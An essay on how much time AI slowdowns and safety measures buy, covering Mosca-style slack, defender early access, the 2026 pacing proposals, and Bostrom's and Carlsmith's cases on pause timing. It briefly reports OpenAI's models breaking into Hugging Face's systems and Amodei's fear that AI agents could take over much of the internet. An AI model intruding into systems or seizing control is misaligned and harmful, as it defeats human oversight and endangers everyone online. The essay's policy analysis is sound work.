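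At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. With better evidence, the same guarantee would require a smaller loss. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted level could require only 7.5 months of safety work at the start. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8 percent if productivity were exactly at the fitted level.

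Extra time can also make things worse. If safety research achieves nothing, rules that reserve computing power for customers and safety, and so slow capability research, raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. This is because the company spends longer running dangerous models without learning how to control them. Under Mosca's rule, a later *z* helps only if the work that makes up *y* is progressing.

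Starting the pause immediately is best in the basic scenario. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained on early models loses its value. If research productivity triples over the transition and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about nine months into the transition.

The model depends on several assumptions that may fail:

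- The company obeys the rules, and regulators can measure the danger and tell safety research from capability research.
- Computing power keeps growing at the same rate whatever the rules are.
- The rival is a fixed deadline, not a competitor that reacts.
- The danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed, so a burst of progress after a pause adds no extra danger.
- Lessons from early models protect later ones in full. If half of that knowledge is lost, the plan needs more than the fitted productivity.

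The 57 and 69 percent figures don't depend on how pessimistic the original forecast was. Gan repeated the calculation with the chance of catastrophe at full speed set to 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and got the same two figures. The figures do depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

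## What can be done when there is too little time?

In Gan's model, a company can run out of time even if it spends all its computing power on safety research. A planner can still reduce the work required or extend the deadline. Slack is *z* + *b* − (*x* + *y*), so cutting a month from the migration time or the exposure time adds as much slack as adding a month to the arrival time or the buffer. The options differ in who can use them and how many months they add.

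### Finishing sooner

The easiest way to shorten *y* is often to start the slowest part first. Suppose a developer needs 30 months to construct a secure building and 6 months to write new access software. Finishing the software before starting the building would take 36 months in total, while starting the building now and writing the software during construction would take 30.

A developer can also do most of the work on a safety measure before deciding whether to use it, as the SL5 task force recommends. If preparation takes two years and activation takes six months, a developer that has already prepared needs six months' warning instead of 30 months'. If the threat never comes, it loses the money it spent on preparation. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, applies the same idea to slowing AI development and calls it "building the brakes".

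Protecting the most exposed systems first shortens *y* where delay would do the most harm, though the whole job takes just as long. A hospital group that can secure ten of its 100 systems a month needs ten months in any order. The ten most exposed systems will be secured after an average of 5.5 months if the group picks systems at random, but within one month if it starts with them.

Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to decide what to protect first at national scale. Governments can start with companies that serve many others, such as cloud providers, because one improvement there protects thousands of customers. They can also start where a failure would do the most damage, taking recovery time into account. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days to restore. Devices at the edge of networks, which attackers can reach from the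 internet, matter in every sector. The security company Mandiant reported that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in such devices.

Hospitals also need tools that fit their systems and people who can install them. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on software that finds and repairs flaws in hospital systems. Its engineers test the software on digital copies of hospital networks. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for engineers to work inside such organisations as well, but don't estimate how many months this would save.

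### Leaving less exposed

Reducing the exposure *x* can sometimes save more years than any speed-up of the migration *y*. The pump controllers in the earlier example had 20 years of exposure, a 3-year migration and a slack of −21 years. Finishing the migration instantly would improve the slack by only 3 years, while replacing each controller after 5 years instead of 20 would improve it by 15. That would still leave a slack of −6 years, so the owner would also have to disconnect the most important pumps.

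Organizations can sometimes shorten the time their data stays sensitive. The payment-card company had three years of slack because its data stayed sensitive for ten. If the card number is the only sensitive part and the company issues new numbers every three years, *x* falls to 3 and the slack rises to ten years. A clinic can't reissue a medical history, so it can only collect less of it and send it to fewer places.

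For AI models, the equivalent is to publish fewer weights. Holding back the weights for six months gives defenders up to six more months, but less if another developer publishes an equally capable model first.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can make deliberate use of the adaptation buffer by giving selected defenders restricted early access to a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had abilities that the public lacked for about two months, and had them for about five months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to matching those abilities.

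Two months is enough for a company to repair many flaws in its own code. A hospital that depends on software maintained by volunteers may need seven months or more, and it wasn't selected for access. OpenAI has argued for giving more defenders access, with stronger functions for those it has checked more closely. This reaches more of the organisations that need help, but each additional user gives attackers another chance to obtain the model.

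The drawback is that everyone else gets the model later, including people who would have used it for medicine or research. Developers can reduce this drawback by restricting only the dangerous functions, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter about what they called the "defenders' window". According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they urged leading AI companies to give the defenders of critical infrastructure access, money and training.

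### The pacing proposals of late 2026

Restricted access lengthens *b*. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies also proposed ways to lengthen *z* by slowing the development of new models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons in September for slowing frontier AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly as those models but was more capable could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier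 development* that other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles, including compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period, whose terms are quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

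Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also started the main training of its next model at least six weeks late, mostly to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Enforcing a delay before internal deployment requires knowing when the delay began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of the model's exact weights. The delay would begin when the auditor received the hash, and the developer could use that version only for safety testing until the delay ended. The delay would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. Training could continue throughout, because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

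On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different way to slow AI development. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

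In Mosca's terms, a fixed wait adds some months to *z* whether or not the safety work is finished. A limit that depends on safeguards ties *z* to *y*, so a company that obeys it can't reach the dangerous capability before the safeguard is ready. That would protect much better, but Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone settles those points, nobody can calculate how much time the limits would gain.

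### Which gaps could a wait close?

Two groups have estimated the effect of Amodei's wait, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model of AI progress. Lifland's second row covers waits of 60 to 90 days, while Gould and Bostock's covers only a 60-day wait.

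| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days or more | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The rule applies to each new model, so it delays superintelligence by more than a single wait. The total delay isn't many times longer, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

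Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, an extra year would require a wait of about six months. The wait would probably need to be longer, because each day of the 60-day wait added less delay than each day of the 14-day one. The AI Futures Project has suggested a nine-month lag instead.

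The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait, a small concession to safety, to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

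A few months could still determine whether a nearly finished measure is ready in time. Anthropic activated its weapons safeguards three months after releasing its previous model, because it had built and tested the main parts in advance. If a developer needs two years to reach SL5, a two-month delay to automated AI research would move its latest start date from the end of December 2026 to the end of February 2027. The same delay would make little difference to a developer that needs four years.

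The wait would give a hospital more time before the next large advance, but it would not protect the hospital from Astra's hacking abilities, since Astra already exists.

A compulsory wait is also a safety measure with its own *y*. Lifland's estimate assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. If the United States took two years to pass and apply the law, about as long as the EU needed for its rules on general-purpose models, the first wait would start in December 2028. Companies can adopt a wait voluntarily within days, but each company that does so then falls behind its competitors.

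*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues from such dates that people should concentrate on work that can produce results within 6 to 12 months, such as persuading companies to slow down without waiting for governments. That follows from the inequality if the threat is sure to arrive soon, but slow measures keep some of their value when the date is uncertain. In the earlier illustration, a measure that took eight years still had a 30 percent chance of being finished in time.

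### Capture, rivals and wasted time

Amodei acknowledged in September that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" when it calls for regulation. They argue that established companies ask for rules because newcomers will find them harder to meet. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's latest proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

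Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It had listed its shares less than two weeks before the November essay appeared, and rules that bind every company would stop rivals from overtaking it while it waited. But some details don't fit the charge of self-interest well. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas a company seeking convenient rules would usually prefer a single federal standard. Anthropic has also delayed its own model in a market where, he says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His motives don't affect how many months a wait would gain, but they are a good reason to let someone else write the details of the rules.

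Rivals who don't wait are a more serious problem, because they can cancel the time gained by slowing down. Suppose a capability will first appear in a leading model in 12 months and in an open-weight model 6 months later. If the leading companies slow down by four months and the open-weight developers don't, the capability still becomes widely available after 18 months. Defenders who start today gain no time, and those who start when the capability first appears have two months to prepare instead of six. The loss would be smaller in practice, because open-weight developers learn from leading models and would probably slow down too.

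Over longer periods, better algorithms let rivals catch up with less hardware. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. If the leader stops completely, a rival with a fraction *s* of its computing power catches up after

8 × log₂(1/*s*) months

A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months to catch up, with a range of 17 to 47. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but automated research could speed them up. A wait of a few months is therefore fairly safe from small rivals but less safe from large ones. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary and would require an agreement with China.

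Extra time also helps only if people use it. Amodei says he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to make such research useful. His argument gives a reason to think AI companies could use extra time for alignment research, but it doesn't cover software repairs, where maintainers had issued patches for only 12 percent of Project Glasswing's reports by November.

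### Bostrom's case for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with its help, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the risk *p* of killing everyone satisfies

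(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The calculation counts only people alive today, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Waiting can still be better if it makes the launch safer. Bostrom divides the time before launch into the years until the system exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help them. In his model, progress is very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and slower after that. In the strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", the best pause is therefore often a few months or a few years long. In some scenarios, it is also best to reach the capability sooner than planned, so that this productive period starts earlier.

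Institutional measures don't fit this pattern. A finished system can help researchers study its behaviour, but it can't make concrete set faster or make a legislature act sooner. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system takes five years to arrive by default, and the best launch date in one case comes after only 1.3 years. SL5 takes an estimated two to four years, and a law takes at least two. If work on both started at the beginning, SL5 would be ready within the default five years and a law might be, but neither would be ready within 1.3 years.

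The pause also depends on measures that take a long time to adopt. A state could steal the system as soon as it exists, so the developer needs strong security before the pause begins. Unless the developer has a long lead, it can pause only if rivals do the same, which requires an agreement and some way to check that everyone is keeping it.

These problems weaken the case for hurrying more than the case for pausing. If the remaining danger is mostly technical, Bostrom's plan may be right, and a pause in 2023 would probably have achieved less than a later one. If much of the danger comes from theft, misuse or unprepared institutions, hurrying leaves less time for the work that can't catch up during a short pause. The deaths he counts, about 62 million a year, still count against delay, so slow measures justify waiting only while they are reducing the risk.

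Bostrom doesn't present his results as policy advice, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance in a dangerous leap when the pause ended.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

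Carlsmith accepts that delay has downsides but gives weight to future generations, and concludes that an ideally coordinated world would probably slow down for at least a few years. He estimates an individual's yearly risk of death at 0.75 percent, and the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. Even if superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

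He also disputes that rivals will always race. Suppose two countries each face a 50 percent chance of human extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may be far more than victory is worth. This is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. The argument fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will see no reason to hold back.

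Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous development for a few years by controlling advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Those would also be the most valuable years for safety research. A delay of a few years would be about long enough to close the gap for SL5 and the faster laws, which a wait of 60 to 90 days cannot do. It would still be too short to finish something like worldwide DNA screening at the pace of the past 20 years.

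He thinks domestic rules are easier than international ones. A national regulator can examine a company's safety evidence and keep its secrets from competitors, as aviation regulators do. An international body with Chinese and American staff would struggle to be trusted with those secrets, and any methods that leaked could help secret projects catch up. He worries most that enforcing a slowdown might concentrate power in one government or one joint project. Democracies could also lose a lead they later need over authoritarian states.

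For these reasons Carlsmith doesn't argue for stopping AI development immediately and indefinitely. He wants governments to be able to slow it if the evidence of danger grows, with rules for when it may continue. Chip tracking and inspection would take time to set up, so governments would have to start on them before they knew whether they would need them.
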